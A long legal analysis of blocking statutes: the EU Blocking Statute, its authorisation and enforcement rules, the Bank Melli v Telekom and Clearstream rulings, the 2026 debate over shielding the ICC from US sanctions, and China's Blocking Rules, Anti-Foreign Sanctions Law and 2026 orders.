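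- the applicant's exposure to the United States, for example through an American parent, a current investigation or an earlier settlement
- the harm to the applicant, such as losses that threaten bankruptcy or the loss of supplies it cannot replace
- the harm to others, including risks to health and safety, jobs, financial stability or the supply of strategic goods
- what the applicant could reasonably do to avoid or reduce the damage

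The Commission sends a draft decision, whether favourable or not, to a committee with one representative from each member state. The Commission has no fixed deadline for deciding. Applying does not suspend the ban, so the company may not comply with the American sanctions until it receives authorisation. A company that applied late in the 2018 wind-down period for those sanctions could have faced American penalties before it had an answer.

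The hardest part for the Ohio manufacturer's German subsidiary might be proving relevant damage, because only harm to EU operators or to the EU counts. The American penalty for the subsidiary's Iranian sales would fall on its parent in Ohio, which is not an EU operator. The subsidiary would therefore have to show, for instance, that the parent would stop supplying components or close the German plant.

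The criteria also create a difficulty for the statute as a whole, because the companies with the strongest case for permission have the most to lose in the United States and would also do most to keep trade with Iran going if they defied US sanctions. If the Commission readily grants them permission, the ban will mainly bind companies that US sanctions could barely hurt. But refusing permission may ruin a European business, when the statute is meant to protect European business from foreign pressure.

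It is unclear how often companies have applied for authorisation. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2021) gives no total, but mentions an authorisation granted in April 2020 to Clearstream, a German securities depository. At the time of the report, the Commission was also reviewing an application from a European company facing a lawsuit over confiscated Cuban property.

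### What companies must report, and what they can recover

Under Article 2, an EU operator must inform the Commission within 30 days of learning that a listed law, or an action based on one, has affected its economic or financial interests. In a company, the duty falls on directors and managers. The Commission may ask for more information but can use it only for the purpose for which the company supplied it.

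Between August 2018 and the start of March 2021, the European Commission received 63 such notifications from twelve member states, 35 about Cuba and 28 about Iran. Eighteen concerned banking problems such as blocked payments, closed accounts and long delays to unrelated transfers. Fifteen concerned business partners that had broken off relations, often in breach of contract. These partners included airlines, software suppliers and delivery companies. One postal company told a customer that the American embargo prevented it from delivering a parcel to Cuba. Another 28 notifying parties described proceedings in the United States, mostly over confiscated Cuban property.

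These figures probably understate the problem. The Commission thought that many more companies were reluctant to invest than the few that had reported it. A company that has quietly left Iran to comply with US sanctions also has little reason to tell the Commission, since it might be reporting its own breach of the Statute.

Articles 4 and 6 give companies more direct help. Article 4 prevents courts and authorities in the EU from recognising or enforcing a foreign decision that gives effect to a listed law. If an American family wins $30 million in Miami from a Spanish hotel company for using confiscated Cuban land, the family cannot collect the money from the company's hotels in Spain, though it can still collect from whatever the company owns in Florida.

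If the hotel company loses money there, Article 6 lets it sue in the EU for all its losses, including legal costs, which is more than Britain's 1980 Act allows. A court can order the seizure and sale of assets that the American family holds in the EU, including shares in European companies. If the family has no such assets, the hotel company may recover nothing even if it wins.

A European exporter harmed by OFAC cannot use Article 6 to recover damages from the US government, because the EU rules on civil jurisdiction that Article 6 relies on do not cover a state's liability for exercising its public authority. The exporter has to find a private defendant. Article 6 allows claims against whoever caused the damage and against intermediaries. That could include a bank that stopped serving the exporter to satisfy US authorities, but the European Commission leaves each court to decide whom to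 hold liable.

Article 5 also covers requests from foreign courts, which makes an American lawsuit harder to defend. The European Commission reported that American courts had twice paused proceedings while a European defendant sought an authorisation.

### The fines

Article 9 leaves member states to set the penalties, which must be "effective, proportional and dissuasive". The maximum fine is €500,000 under German foreign trade law and about €600,000 under a Spanish law of 1998.

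American penalties can be much larger than German ones. The Commission's 2021 report puts the American civil fine at up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction. If the German subsidiary sells €20 million of machinery to Iran, its parent could owe about €40 million. If the subsidiary cancels the sale on Washington's instructions, the German fine cannot exceed €500,000. A company that compared only these official penalties would cancel, but the customer may also claim damages.

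In January 2021 the European Commission announced that it would consider amending the statute to deter foreign sanctions more strongly and reduce the cost of compliance. It consulted the public until that November, but no amendment followed.

### After the EU restored its own sanctions on Iran

The statute protects trade that EU law allows, and since September 2025 EU law has allowed much less trade with Iran. Two days after the UN snapback of 27 September, the EU announced that it was restoring its own sanctions. Crowell & Moring's *The EU and UK Act to Implement the Iran Sanctions Snapback* (2025) lists bans on supplying Iran with gold and with items for nuclear and missile programmes. The restored rules also ban imports of Iranian oil, gas and petrochemicals, ban the sale of key equipment for the energy industry, and freeze the assets of Iran's central bank and other large Iranian banks.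 Mayer Brown (2025) describes a grace period until 1 January 2026 for some older contracts for goods with both civil and military uses.

A European refiner that turns down Iranian crude no longer has to show that it acted for its own reasons, because EU law now requires the refusal. EU law may well also forbid the Ohio manufacturer's German subsidiary to sell pumps to an Iranian refinery. In both cases, EU law no longer conflicts with US sanctions.

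US and EU law still conflict where EU law permits the trade. If the German subsidiary sells its pumps to an Iranian food factory instead, the American ban on Iranian business by US-owned companies still applies, and so does the European ban on obeying it. Getting paid would be harder than before, because the EU has frozen the assets of the largest Iranian banks. The statute also remains fully relevant to Cuba, on which the EU has no comparable embargo.

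The Commission did not shorten the Annex to match, although Article 1 allows it to remove laws that no longer harm European interests. It did not add any laws either. In May 2026 its web page on the statute still described the Annex as consisting of American measures on Cuba and Iran, and the 2018 update appears to be the latest.

### The sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. All EU states are among its 125 members, but the United States and Israel are not. In February 2025, after the Court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which authorises sanctions on people involved in the Court's investigations of Americans and certain allies. The United States first sanctioned individuals, including judges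 and prosecutors, and on 9 October 2026 put the Court itself on the SDN list.

Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026) describes four licences that OFAC issued on the same day. The broadest allows people to maintain or wind down their dealings for 180 days, until 7 April 2027. The others cover telecommunications and business software, pensions, and the detention of certain prisoners. The State Department said the 180 days would give member states time to make progress on American concerns, and that it could adjust the period depending on that progress.

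The Court depends heavily on American suppliers. According to the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), a Court official said that at the start of 2025 more than 90 percent of the Court's work relied directly or indirectly on American companies, and the Court has since reduced that dependence. European banks and insurers are not US persons, but they could face secondary sanctions for helping the Court.

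Politicians speak of "activating" the Blocking Statute, which is already in force. They mean adding Executive Order 14203 to the Annex, by the procedure the Commission used in 2018:

1. The Commission concludes that the order applies extraterritorially and harms both the EU and people exercising rights under its treaties. It then adopts a delegated act, a measure that changes the Annex without a new vote of the EU legislature.
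2. It notifies the Parliament and the Council at once.
3. Each has two months to object. Either can extend that period by four months, and if both announce early that they will not object, the act can take effect sooner.

The Commission would have to adopt the listing by about 7 February 2027 for it to be in force when the licence expires, assuming nobody extends the period. With an extension, the procedure takes six months, so even an act adopted on the day of the designation would have come into force two days too late.

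It is also unclear whether the statute would protect every EU business that deals with the Court. Article 1 protects people engaged in international trade, or in moving capital, between the EU and other countries. A Dutch bank that receives Japan's contribution to the Court probably qualifies. A caterer in The Hague that sells lunches to the Court may not, even if the Commission lists the order. The caterer could argue that the American threat comes from abroad, and that the Court is an international organisation financed largely across borders.

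Supporters of an immediate listing think the damage begins well before the licence expires. The Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026), dated 20 October, warned that fear of secondary sanctions was already making it harder for civil society groups to file evidence, represent victims or pay for projects. Reboul's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) argues that condemning the sanctions is not enough and that the Commission should act before the licence runs out. The EU had already tried restraint in 2025, when it took no countermeasures after the United States sanctioned a French and a Slovenian judge of the Court. Delo's *Bruselj pri ameriških sankcijah najraje tišči glavo v pesek* complains that European firms followed the American sanctions although these did not bind them.

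Social Europe's *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* concedes that the statute has performed poorly but expects it to work better for the Court, because companies that supply it with meals or electricity have far less to lose in the United States than banks that traded with Iran. This is plausible for a caterer but less so for the bank through which the Court pays the caterer. That bank may depend on dollars as much as any bank that left Iran, and if it closes the account, the caterer's willingness to supply the Court will not help for long.

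The Commission preferred to negotiate first. On 19 October its spokesperson said that the statute remained "on the table" and that preparations were under way, but that the Commission still hoped for a better outcome, according to Anews' *EU weighs activating blocking statute to protect ICC from US sanctions* (2026). Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called the statute a last resort on 9 November. She said the EU still had almost six months to find alternatives, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026), though it had just under five. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called the statute a "nuclear option", although the Netherlands had asked Brussels to prepare it, according to Voice of Vienna's *Europe Moves to Protect ICC From US Measures*.

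Waiting is reasonable because most suppliers can serve the Court without choosing between two governments while the licence lasts, and a listing would signal a confrontation that diplomacy might still avoid. But the Commission could adopt the act now and keep negotiating during the two months of scrutiny, so a wish to talk does not by itself justify delay. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) also objects to the talks, calling the licence an ultimatum and citing reports that some member states were considering limits on the Court's power over heads of state or citizens of non-member countries.

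On 25 November the European Parliament called for the statute to cover the threat to the Court. The Brussels Times' *EU urged to shield global justice system from rising foreign pressure* (2026) gives the vote as 438 to 168, with 38 abstentions. The resolution does not bind the Commission, but it makes Parliament unlikely to object to a delegated act extending the statute. In early December there was still no sign that the Commission had adopted one.

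Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From ‘Financial Strangulation’ by Trump* reports that on 2 December Amnesty International and the International Federation for Human Rights asked the EU to let the Court open an account at the European Central Bank, whose statute allows it to deal with international organisations. They also wanted publicly owned banks with little American business to serve the Court's sanctioned officials. Listing Executive Order 14203 under the Blocking Statute would forbid private banks to stop serving the Court on Washington's orders, while an account at the central bank would let the Court pay its staff and suppliers even if private banks did stop.

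## How European courts judge a company that cut off a sanctioned customer

The leading case on the EU Blocking Statute is *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. Telekom Deutschland, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, supplied all the telephone and internet connections for the German offices of Bank Melli Iran, which belongs to the Iranian state. The contract was worth about €2,000 a month. Telekom cut the bank off in November 2018, days after the United States reimposed its sanctions on Iran. The bank sued, and judges in Hamburg had to decide whether Telekom had acted to comply with the American sanctions, which the statute forbade. They asked the Court of Justice how to determine this, and its ruling now guides courts in every member state.

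### Telekom's two letters

The bank had always paid its bills on time, and it needed the lines to do business in Germany. The contract was trivial for Telekom, which had far more at stake in the United States. More than 50,000 of the group's 270,000 employees worked there, and it earned about half its turnover there. It was also trying to merge its American subsidiary with a competitor, Sprint, in a deal worth billions. The German lawyer Markus Lieberknecht thinks this was plainly a bad time to anger American officials over a minor contract in Hamburg.

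The sanctions on Bank Melli took effect on 5 November 2018. Eleven days later Telekom terminated all the bank's contracts with immediate effect, and it did the same to at least four other customers in Germany with links to Iran. The regional court in Hamburg ordered Telekom to keep providing service until the ordinary notice periods ended, the last of them in January 2021. On 11 December Telekom sent a second letter ending the contracts "as of the earliest possible date", without giving a reason. German law normally lets either side end an open-ended service contract by giving notice, without stating a reason.

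The regional court upheld the second termination in May 2019, according to Linklaters' *The CJEU rules on the interpretation of Article 5*, and the bank appealed. German courts disagreed about the statute at the time. Judges in Cologne had held that it applied only if an American authority had ordered the company to act, and that a company could end a contract for reasons related to American foreign policy. The appeal court in Hamburg doubted this. In March 2020 it paused the case and put four questions to the Court of Justice.

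### Threats count, and customers can sue

On the first question, the Court held that a company can "comply" with American law even when no American authority has ordered it to do anything. Article 5 mentions requests of foreign courts only as one example of what a company must not obey. The Court added that the threat of consequences can be enough for these laws to work. If the ban applied only after an American order, it would miss most of the companies that comply.

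The Court then had to decide whether Bank Melli could rely on the statute at all, since the EU wrote it to protect European companies and an Iranian state bank was using it against one. Before the Court rules in a case like this, an independent adviser called an Advocate General publishes a proposed answer. Hogan (2021), in *Opinion of Advocate General Hogan*, set out the arguments against the bank at length. They were that the statute mentions no rights for sanctioned parties, that it leaves penalties to the member states, and that a private right to sue would force one business to deal with another.

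He nevertheless sided with the bank. If governments alone could enforce the ban, companies in a member state unwilling to enforce it could quietly comply with US sanctions, and others would follow. He also imagined an American company asking a German court to enforce a sanctions-based judgment against Bank Melli. Article 4 bars such enforcement, and nobody would doubt that the bank could invoke it, even though Article 4 does not mention the rights of Iranian banks either.

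The Court agreed that a customer can sue, because national courts must give full effect to a clear and unconditional ban even though member states have the power to set fines. Telekom had relied on the Commission's guidance that companies are free to leave Iran, but the Court held that this guidance is not binding.

### Who has to prove the motive

Nothing in the statute makes a company explain why it is ending a contract, even with a customer on the SDN list, and the Court declined to invent such a duty. Under the ordinary German rule, Bank Melli would then have had to prove Telekom's motive. The Court thought this could make the ban impossible to enforce, because the evidence usually sits in the company's own files, where business secrecy may protect it. It divided the work as follows:

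1. The company may end the contract without giving a reason.
2. A customer who thinks the company was obeying a listed American law can sue, and sets out the facts that point that way.
3. The judge considers all the available evidence. If it suggests at first sight that the company was complying with a listed law, and the company has no authorisation, the company must prove that its conduct was not intended to comply.
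4. If the company cannot prove this, it has breached Article 5. In Germany a legal act that violates a statutory ban is normally void, so the contract continues, unless that result would be disproportionate.

Telekom's November letters gave Bank Melli strong evidence for the third step. Hogan thought the timing might "tell its own tale", though he left the inference to the judges in Hamburg. To rebut it, Telekom would have needed something like a plan from early 2018 to switch off an old network for every business customer in the city. Minutes of a board meeting that discussed only Iran and the American market would have defeated its defence.

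Hogan's test would have been harder on companies than the Court's. A customer would only have to show that a listed law might worry the company and that the customer met the usual conditions for being served. The company would then have to justify ending the contract or turning away a new customer. He accepted that a business may refuse to deal with Iran on ethical grounds, but only if it could show a coherent and systematic policy of doing so. The Court required evidence that the company had actually complied with a listed law before the burden shifts, and it addressed only the ending of contracts.

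A company may have both commercial and sanctions-related reasons for cutting off a customer. In its reference to the Court of Justice, the Hamburg court suggested that a purely economic reason with no specific connection to the sanctions is lawful, but that a company acting out of fear for its American sales is complying with them. The Court of Justice neither adopted nor rejected this distinction, though its remark about threats lends it some support. If the distinction holds, a company that gives up a small Iranian business to protect a large American one has breached the statute, even if the decision made commercial sense.

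### When the loss is too great

A court that voids a termination forces a company to keep a customer it no longer wants. That limits the freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The Court held that the statute may limit this freedom because the limit has a basis in law, serves the EU's interests, and left Telekom free to end the contracts for any reason other than obeying the listed laws. But the burden on the company must also be proportionate.

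The national judge therefore weighs the aims of the statute against the likelihood and size of the economic loss the company would face if it had to keep the customer. In Telekom's case, the group could have lost half its turnover at worst, but it is far from obvious that Washington would punish a telephone company over one branch's phone lines. Hogan observed that neither the Hamburg court nor the parties had named the American provision that would apply to Deutsche Telekom if it kept the bank as a customer. The Court did not say how a judge should weigh a small chance of an enormous loss.

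The Court of Justice said that Telekom's failure to ask the Commission for authorisation to comply with the US sanctions was relevant. A company that never asks gives up its chance of lawful relief from the burden it complains about. If courts ignored this, companies could comply without asking and plead hardship only if a customer sued.

Companies have reasons not to apply for authorisation. The German law firm SNB Law expects the Commission to grant few authorisations, and points out that an application can suggest that the company is breaching Article 5. A company that says it left Iran for commercial reasons weakens that claim by requesting permission to obey the sanctions. In principle such a company needs no authorisation, and not having applied hurts it only if it fails to prove its commercial reasons. But it has to decide whether to apply without knowing whether a judge will believe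 it.

The judge must not count a possible German fine among the company's losses. Whoever sets the fine must instead take into account that the company has already had to keep the customer.

Hogan would not have let a court uphold a termination on grounds of proportionality. In his view, the authorisation procedure already protected companies adequately, and a court that found a breach had to order the company to keep serving the customer, if necessary under threat of recurring penalty payments. He took no pleasure in this result, called the statute "a very blunt instrument" and suggested that the EU legislature reconsider it. The Court's approach is more lenient towards companies but makes the outcome of a case much harder to predict.

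### Back in Germany

When the Hamburg appeal court ruled again in 2022, it read the word "comply" very broadly. A company complies with a listed law if it gives up business because it wants to obey that law, even if the business would not have violated it. Showing afterwards that the American sanctions never covered telephone lines therefore does not help the company on this point. It may even hurt the company's case, because if the sanctions did not apply, it had little to lose by keeping the customer. Whether Telekom's possible losses saved the termination can be safely established only from the judgment itself (BeckRS 2022, 29655).

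The higher regional court in Frankfurt later applied the rule on motive against a bank. The customer, a German citizen of Iranian descent, had held accounts there for more than thirty years. OFAC put him on its sanctions list in 2020, and that November the bank closed his accounts, including his securities holdings and credit cards. On 27 June 2025 the court held that the bank had breached Article 5 and owed him compensation, according to Tehran Bureau's *German court rebukes bank over U.S. sanctions compliance*. The judges inferred the bank's motive mainly from the timing of the closures.

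A written policy evidently helps a company only if the company has followed it. The bank cited an internal policy on Iran from 2007, which was roughly the kind of evidence Hogan had in mind. The court rejected it because the bank had kept the customer for thirteen years while the policy was in force and acted only after OFAC did.

The bank closed his accounts a second time in March 2022, and it won the dispute over that closure. OFAC had by then taken the man off the list, so the bank could no longer have been acting to comply with the listing. He therefore had more protection against his bank while he was under American sanctions than afterwards. This is odd, but it follows from the statute, which forbids one motive for dropping a customer and gives nobody a right to a bank account.

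### The customers of Clearstream

Unlike the companies in these cases, Clearstream Banking, part of the Deutsche Börse group, had an authorisation. It is a securities depository, so it holds shares and bonds for other institutions and passes on the payments they earn. It is the only bank licensed to do this in Germany, so its customers could not easily go elsewhere, and serious American penalties could have hurt many people besides its shareholders.

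On 28 April 2020 the Commission allowed Clearstream to comply with certain American laws when handling IFIC Holding's securities and funds. The permission lasted twelve months, and IEU Monitoring reports that the Commission renewed it in 2021 and 2022. The Iranian state indirectly holds the shares of IFIC, a German company with stakes in several German businesses. Clearstream stopped passing on payments to IFIC. IFIC asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul the Commission's decisions.

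IFIC complained that the Commission had considered neither IFIC's interests nor whether a less onerous solution existed. The General Court dismissed the case on 12 July 2023, holding that the Commission "did not err" on either point, as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Court Allows Unit of Deutsche Boerse to Comply with US sanctions*. The second paragraph of Article 5 supports this reading, since its only test is serious damage to the applicant or to the EU. Yet the result is uncomfortable, because IFIC is incorporated in Germany, so the statute binds it like any other EU company and is supposed to protect it from American sanctions. The Commission allowed one German company to apply those sanctions to another without weighing the harm to the second.

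The other challenge came from the Munich branch of Middle East Bank, an Iranian bank. Clearstream had blocked the bank's securities after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal in 2018, but applied for authorisation only in 2021. The Commission granted authorisation for twelve months in April 2023 and granted it again in June 2024. Cassidy Levy Kent's *General Court of the EU Issues Blocking Statute Decision* (2025) explains that the bank wanted its securities back. The bank lost on 10 December 2025, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) summarises the reasons.

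*Secrecy and the right to be heard.* The Commission had invited the bank to comment before the first decision. Afterwards it sent the bank a description of what that decision covered, but never the full text of the first decision or the second. The bank argued that this infringed its procedural rights. The General Court held that the statute gives the target of foreign sanctions no role in the procedure. The Commission may choose to hear the target, but doing so does not oblige it to hand over the decision. The bank could still challenge both decisions in court, and did, without having received the full text of either.

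Both authorisations also applied retroactively, covering a period before the Commission adopted them. EU law allows this only exceptionally, when the purpose requires it and the decision respects the legitimate expectations of those concerned. The court accepted the Commission's reasons, which concerned the risks to Clearstream and to the EU. The bank argued that the Commission's guidance had led it to expect that an authorisation would never be retroactive, but the court held that the guidance had not limited the Commission's power in this way. This gives some relief to a company threatened with American penalties while it waits for a decision, though it will learn only later whether the authorisation covers the waiting period.

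The bank also complained that the authorisations were too broad and ignored activities that fell outside the American measures. The court replied that they covered only what the listed laws required Clearstream to do, and that the Commission did not have to sort the bank's assets into those the American laws reached and those they did not. If Clearstream froze more than it had to, the authorisations would not cover the excess. In practice, though, Clearstream first decides which assets the American laws reach, and the customer has to find any error and challenge it in court.

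The losing party in a General Court case has about two months to appeal to the Court of Justice, on points of law only. Anyone relying on either judgment should first check the Court's register for an appeal.

### Have the courts emptied the statute?

Readers drew opposite conclusions from the Bank Melli ruling, and each fairly describes part of the judgment. Mondaq's *Locked-In by the EU Blocking-Ordinance* warned companies that the ruling materially restricted their right to end contracts. The Lincoln Daily News headline, *EU firms can scrap Iran deals if U.S. sanctions' costs too high*, presented the ruling as giving companies a way to end them.

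A critic would say that the proportionality test matters more. It depends on how much harm the United States is likely to do to the company, so a more credible American threat makes it easier for a European judge to excuse compliance with the sanctions. The authorisation criteria already favour the companies with the most to lose in the United States, and the test gives those companies a second way to escape the ban. If a customer then challenges the authorisation, his own losses do not count.

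The usual reply is that nobody could enforce the statute without a proportionality test. If the Court had followed Hogan, a judge in Hamburg might have had to order Telekom to put its American business at risk for a customer paying €2,000 a month. Some judges would do so, but I suspect many would find a reason to believe the company's account of its motives, which would weaken the rule on proof for every later customer. A proportionality test lets a judge say openly that the company obeyed American law and then decide what should follow. It also gives the Court an answer to the objection that the statute violates the Charter.

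The Frankfurt judgment gives this reply some support. A private customer sued a German bank under the statute and won, and the court did not let the bank rely on a reason it had found afterwards. Private suits matter more because the German authorities had apparently fined nobody under the statute by 2020. The claim that the courts made the statute ineffective therefore looks wrong for a company with little American business, which will struggle to show a disproportionate loss, but it is much closer to the truth for a company like Clearstream.

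For companies in between, the outcome depends largely on what proof of likely loss a national court demands. Most big exporters will meet the standard if they need only show large American sales and a sanctions law that might apply. A telephone company with one Iranian customer will probably fail, however, if it has to show that OFAC has punished foreigners for something similar.

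## China's blocking rules and the orders issued in 2026

The EU lists in an annex the American laws that its companies must not obey, but China has no such list. One Chinese law lets companies comply with an American sanction until a ministry issues an order against it. Under another, complying may be illegal from the day Washington announces the sanction, even if no Chinese official has said so. China built up these laws from 2021. In May 2026 it issued its first bans on complying with specific foreign measures, one against American sanctions and the other against an investigation by the European Commission.

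### The Blocking Rules of 2021

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued its Blocking Rules on 9 January 2021 with the approval of the State Council, the Chinese cabinet. MOFCOM's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021) cover foreign measures that wrongly stop Chinese citizens or companies from doing normal business with a third country. They apply to an American threat against a Chinese refinery for buying Iranian oil, but not to an American ban on exporting American chips to China, which involves no third country. The Rules also exclude measures provided for by a treaty that binds China, such as UN sanctions.

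The procedure has three steps:

1. A Chinese citizen or company that a foreign measure stops from trading with a third country must report this to MOFCOM within 30 days. The ministry keeps the report confidential if asked.
2. A group of government departments led by MOFCOM decides whether the measure is unjustified. Article 6 tells it to consider whether the measure violates international law, how it might affect China's sovereignty, security and development interests, how it might affect Chinese citizens and companies, and anything else that matters.
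3. If the group finds the measure unjustified, it may have MOFCOM issue a prohibition order, under which nobody bound by it may accept, execute or observe the measure. The group can suspend or withdraw the order later.

The government does not have to issue a prohibition order, even against a measure it considers unjustified, and it issued none for more than five years. OFAC designated the refiner Luqing Petrochemical in March 2025. A shipping agent in Qingdao that stopped serving Luqing that spring violated no prohibition order, because MOFCOM did not issue one until May 2026.

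Chinese citizens and companies can apply to MOFCOM for an exemption from an order, stating their reasons and how far the exemption should go. The ministry must decide within 30 days, or sooner in an emergency. This is better for the applicant than the EU procedure, which has no deadline, though the 30 days start only when MOFCOM accepts the application. The Rules do not explain what an applicant has to prove, whereas the EU requires a company to show serious damage and lists fourteen criteria that the Commission will consider.

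If a Chinese person or company disobeys an order or fails to report truthfully, MOFCOM can issue a warning, set a deadline for correcting the breach, and impose a fine. The Rules set no maximum fine, so a company cannot compare the fine with its possible losses in the United States, as it could under Germany's €500,000 limit.

Under Article 11, if a Chinese bank obeys an order and loses its dollar accounts as a result, government departments "may provide necessary support based on specific circumstances". Britain's 1980 Act and the EU statute largely left companies to deal with such losses themselves. The bank has no right to this support, and the Rules set no amount. State help could still matter a great deal to a bank or refinery with close ties to the government, but a foreign-owned company could hardly plan on it.

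### A ban that needs no order

China's legislature passed the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (AFSL) five months later, in June 2021. Article 12 forbids organisations and individuals to implement, or help implement, "discriminatory restrictive measures" that a foreign state takes against Chinese citizens and organisations. The ban applies without a prohibition order or any other official finding. Chinese companies harmed by a breach can sue, and for several years such suits were the main way the ban could affect a foreign business.

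A company therefore has to judge for itself whether a foreign measure is discriminatory. This is easier for American sanctions over forced labour in Xinjiang, a region in western China, because they specifically target Chinese producers. The sanctions on the refineries are harder to classify. The United States threatens buyers of Iranian oil in any country, so a bank could argue that the sanctions do not discriminate against China. A refinery could reply that nearly all the buyers are Chinese and that the American measure in question names a Chinese company. MOFCOM cited the AFSL among the legal grounds for its May order, which suggests that it would side with the refinery.

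The AFSL also lets the government impose its own sanctions. It can put foreigners on a countermeasures list, freeze their property in China, refuse them entry and forbid people in China to deal with them. Such a listing works much like an OFAC designation, with the obligations falling on people inside China.

In March 2025 the State Council added implementing provisions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *MOFCOM Places the Responsible Business Alliance on China’s Countermeasure List* (2026), the ban on dealing with a listed foreigner can now extend to fields such as education, science, legal services, health and sport. Anyone in China who violates such a ban may be barred from government contracts, foreign trade or cross-border data transfers, and from leaving the country.

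### Orders 834 and 835

On 13 April 2026 Premier Li Qiang issued Order 835, a State Council regulation on countering "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction" by foreign states. It took effect immediately. A foreign measure no longer needs to be a sanction, or to interfere with trade with a third country, for China to counter it. The law firm Reed Smith lists the factors that officials must weigh. Most resemble those in the Blocking Rules, and the main addition is whether the conduct has an "appropriate nexus" with the foreign state that wants to regulate it.

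HK01's *《反外國不當域外管轄條例》發布* reports that under Order 835, China also claims the right to regulate conduct that has an appropriate connection with China. Beijing therefore does not object to all extraterritorial law, and its own officials decide which connections are appropriate. The European Communities relied on the lack of such a connection with the United States when they protested against the Siberian pipeline ban.

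The Ministry of Justice makes the finding, together with other departments, and may announce it publicly. Once it has found a measure improper, no organisation or individual may implement the measure or help to do so. Reed Smith describes the enforcement powers:

- Officials can summon a company that disobeys and tell it to correct its conduct.
- They can issue an order to that company or person alone. Violating this individual order can lead to fines, exclusion from government procurement, and limits on trade, data transfers and travel.
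- They can put foreigners who promote or take part in the measure on a new "Malicious Entity List", which allows asset freezes, entry bans and fines. These penalties can extend to companies that a listed foreigner controls.

A company that ignores a public announcement seems to face a summons or a lawsuit first, and administrative penalties only if it also defies an order addressed to it. Order 835 creates no new crimes, but prosecutors can use existing criminal law. HK01 reports that Order 835 also provides for exemptions.

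About a week earlier, the State Council had issued Order 834 on the security of industrial and supply chains. It lets officials act against anyone who violates Chinese law by investigating supply chains or collecting information about them inside China (Morrison Foerster, *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026*, 2026). It also allows countermeasures, including special levies, against foreigners whose discriminatory conduct threatens those supply chains. MOFCOM followed the order on 22 June with detailed measures for supply-chain investigations (National Law Review, *China’s Ministry of Commerce Releases Draft Provisions Targeting Foreign Entities*, 2026).

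The main laws start to bind companies at different moments:

| Law | What it forbids people to comply with | When the ban begins |
|---|---|---|
| EU Blocking Statute | Listed American laws on Cuba and Iran | When the law enters the Annex |
| China's Blocking Rules | Foreign measures that wrongly restrict Chinese trade with third countries | When MOFCOM issues a prohibition order |
| AFSL, Article 12 | "Discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations | When the foreign state adopts the measure |
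| Order 835 | "Improper extraterritorial jurisdiction" of any kind | When the Ministry of Justice finds the measure improper |

A standing list gives companies notice, but it goes out of date, and the EU's list probably does not cover Executive Order 13902 itself. MOFCOM can issue an order against a new American measure within days. Issuing orders case by case also lets Beijing ignore most American sanctions and contest only those it chooses, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the companies involved. Managers can predict little from the text of the Rules because the decision is largely political. The AFSL leaves the fewest gaps, but a company may not find out that it has breached the law until somebody sues it.

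### The first prohibition order

MOFCOM issued its first prohibition order on 2 May 2026, eight days after OFAC designated Hengli Petrochemical and shortly before President Trump's visit to China. The order covers American sanctions on Hengli and the four other refining companies that OFAC had listed since March 2025. *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026), from the newsletter Geopolitechs, gives a full translation. The order sets out its legal grounds, followed by a single operative sentence that names the five companies and Executive Orders 13902 and 13846 "and other provisions", and provides that the sanctions imposed on the companies over Iranian oil "shall not be recognized, enforced or observed".

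The order covers only sanctions imposed on the five refineries over Iranian oil. It does not cover the roughly 40 shipping companies and vessels that OFAC sanctioned on the same day as Hengli, so an insurer in Shanghai that turns one of them away does not violate it. The order also would not apply if OFAC listed one of the refineries again for buying Russian oil.

Squire Patton Boggs' *China Issues Its First Blocking Order* notes that MOFCOM gave no details of how companies should implement the order. It is unclear whether the shipping agent in Qingdao who dropped Luqing a year earlier must now take it back, because the order took effect on publication and neither it nor the Rules deals with relationships that had already ended. A bank may also have ordinary reasons to refuse a refinery a loan, such as the refinery's debts. The order presumably still allows this, since it forbids only complying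 with the American sanctions, but a Chinese court will then have to work out the bank's motive, as the judges in Hamburg did with Telekom's.

The clearest breach of the Chinese order would be a global company policy of refusing all business with anyone on the SDN list. Many multinationals have such a policy, though it goes further than American law requires. Suppose the Chinese subsidiary of a German chemicals group refuses to buy solvents from Hengli for renminbi because the group's software has flagged the name. American law did not forbid the purchase, though making it would have exposed the group to secondary sanctions. The Chinese order forbids companies to observe the American sanctions, so the refusal breaches it.

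MOFCOM issued its order under the older Rules even though Order 835 was already in force. Debevoise, an American law firm, reads this as restraint in *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), since Order 835 arguably reaches further outside China. To reassure foreign investors, MOFCOM's spokesperson also said that the order did not affect the protection of foreign-invested companies' lawful rights, according to Zhong (2026), in *Beijing hits back at US sanctions on Chinese firms*. But the German subsidiary is itself a foreign-invested company, and it still has to obey the order.

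### Whom the order binds

The order does not specify who must obey it. Law firms agree that it binds Chinese citizens and companies registered in China, including the subsidiaries of foreign groups, but they disagree about foreign citizens who work in China. Debevoise says the order covers them, while Squire Patton Boggs says it does not. In Squire Patton Boggs's example, the Chinese subsidiary of an American company must obey the order, but an American executive who works there need not.

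US law bars that executive, as a US person, from dealing with the five refineries wherever she works. If Debevoise is right, China forbids her to follow that rule. On Squire Patton Boggs's reading, she would not personally break Chinese law by refusing to sign, though the subsidiary would still have a legal problem.

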